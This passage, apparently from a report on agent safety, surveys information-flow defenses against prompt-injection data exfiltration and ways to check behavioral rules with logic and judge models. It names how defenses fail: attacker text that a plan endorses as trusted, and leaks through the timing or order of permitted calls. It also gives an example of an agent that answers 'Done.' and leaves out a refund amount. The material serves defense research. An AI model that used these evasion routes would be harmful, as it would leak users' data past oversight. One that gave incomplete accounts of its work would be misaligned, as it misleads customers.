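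FORGE also has a narrower rule, which blocks an email to an outsider only if it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. With this rule, none of five attempts to make an agent send out a secret file succeeded, while all five succeeded when a prompt forbade it instead. The rule allows the lunch order as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. It also allows an agent that has read only trusted files to email a medical record to the caterer, so it protects against attackers but not against the agent's own mistakes.

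FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), checks the email itself. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to untrusted ones. In other cases, a separate model compares the message with the protected records, and FlowSeal can ask the agent to rewrite the message without the protected data. In one example, the agent replaced a sensitive entry on a shared page with a general one. FlowSeal would allow the lunch order, but it relies on a model's judgement, and that model would not flag agent C's "Friday".

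Non-interference can be proved for part of the problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents' plans, in which data is labeled, and proves that plans comply with the policy even if an attacker controls the model. The theorem holds fully only for plans that never "endorse" data, which means declaring untrusted data trusted. If a plan endorses an attacker's text, the text passes the checks, and both successful attacks in the paper's tests worked this way. The proof also assumes that all data sources are part of the program.

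An agent can leak information without sending a suspicious email. Tiffany and colleagues note that a compromised agent can do this through the timing or order of permitted calls, and Sapien doesn't prevent it.

### Concise answers and rare escalations

The rule "escalate rarely" has to be checked across many runs, because a single run with one transfer to a human is fine if the agent transfers 2 customers in 100 and a problem if it transfers 90. A limit on transfers per conversation can't express this. A limit of one would allow an agent to transfer every customer once, and a limit of zero would forbid the transfers that some customers need.

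A program can check a rule that the agent should "rarely" transfer customers by comparing the share of runs with a transfer to a target. It should use the result to alert the owner, not to block transfers, because a customer who arrives after the day's quota is used up may have a partly flown trip, for which the airline policy requires a transfer. The rule behind "rarely" is usually that the agent should transfer a customer only when it can't help, and checking that again depends on judging the request.

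"Be concise" could become G ¬long_message, where long_message is true of messages over 100 words. A run violates this formula if the user asks for the full itinerary of an eight-flight trip and the agent needs 150 words to give it. A run in which the agent answers a question about a refund with "Done." and leaves out the amount satisfies it.

Whether a better proposition helps depends on what the owner wants. If the aim is to save money, the rule is a limit on length, and *AgentLTL* can refer to totals such as the number of tokens in a run. If the owner means "no longer than the question requires", a person or a model has to compare each answer with its question. Averaging such a judge's scores over many runs is safer than using one score to block a message, because occasional mistakes matter less in an average. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.
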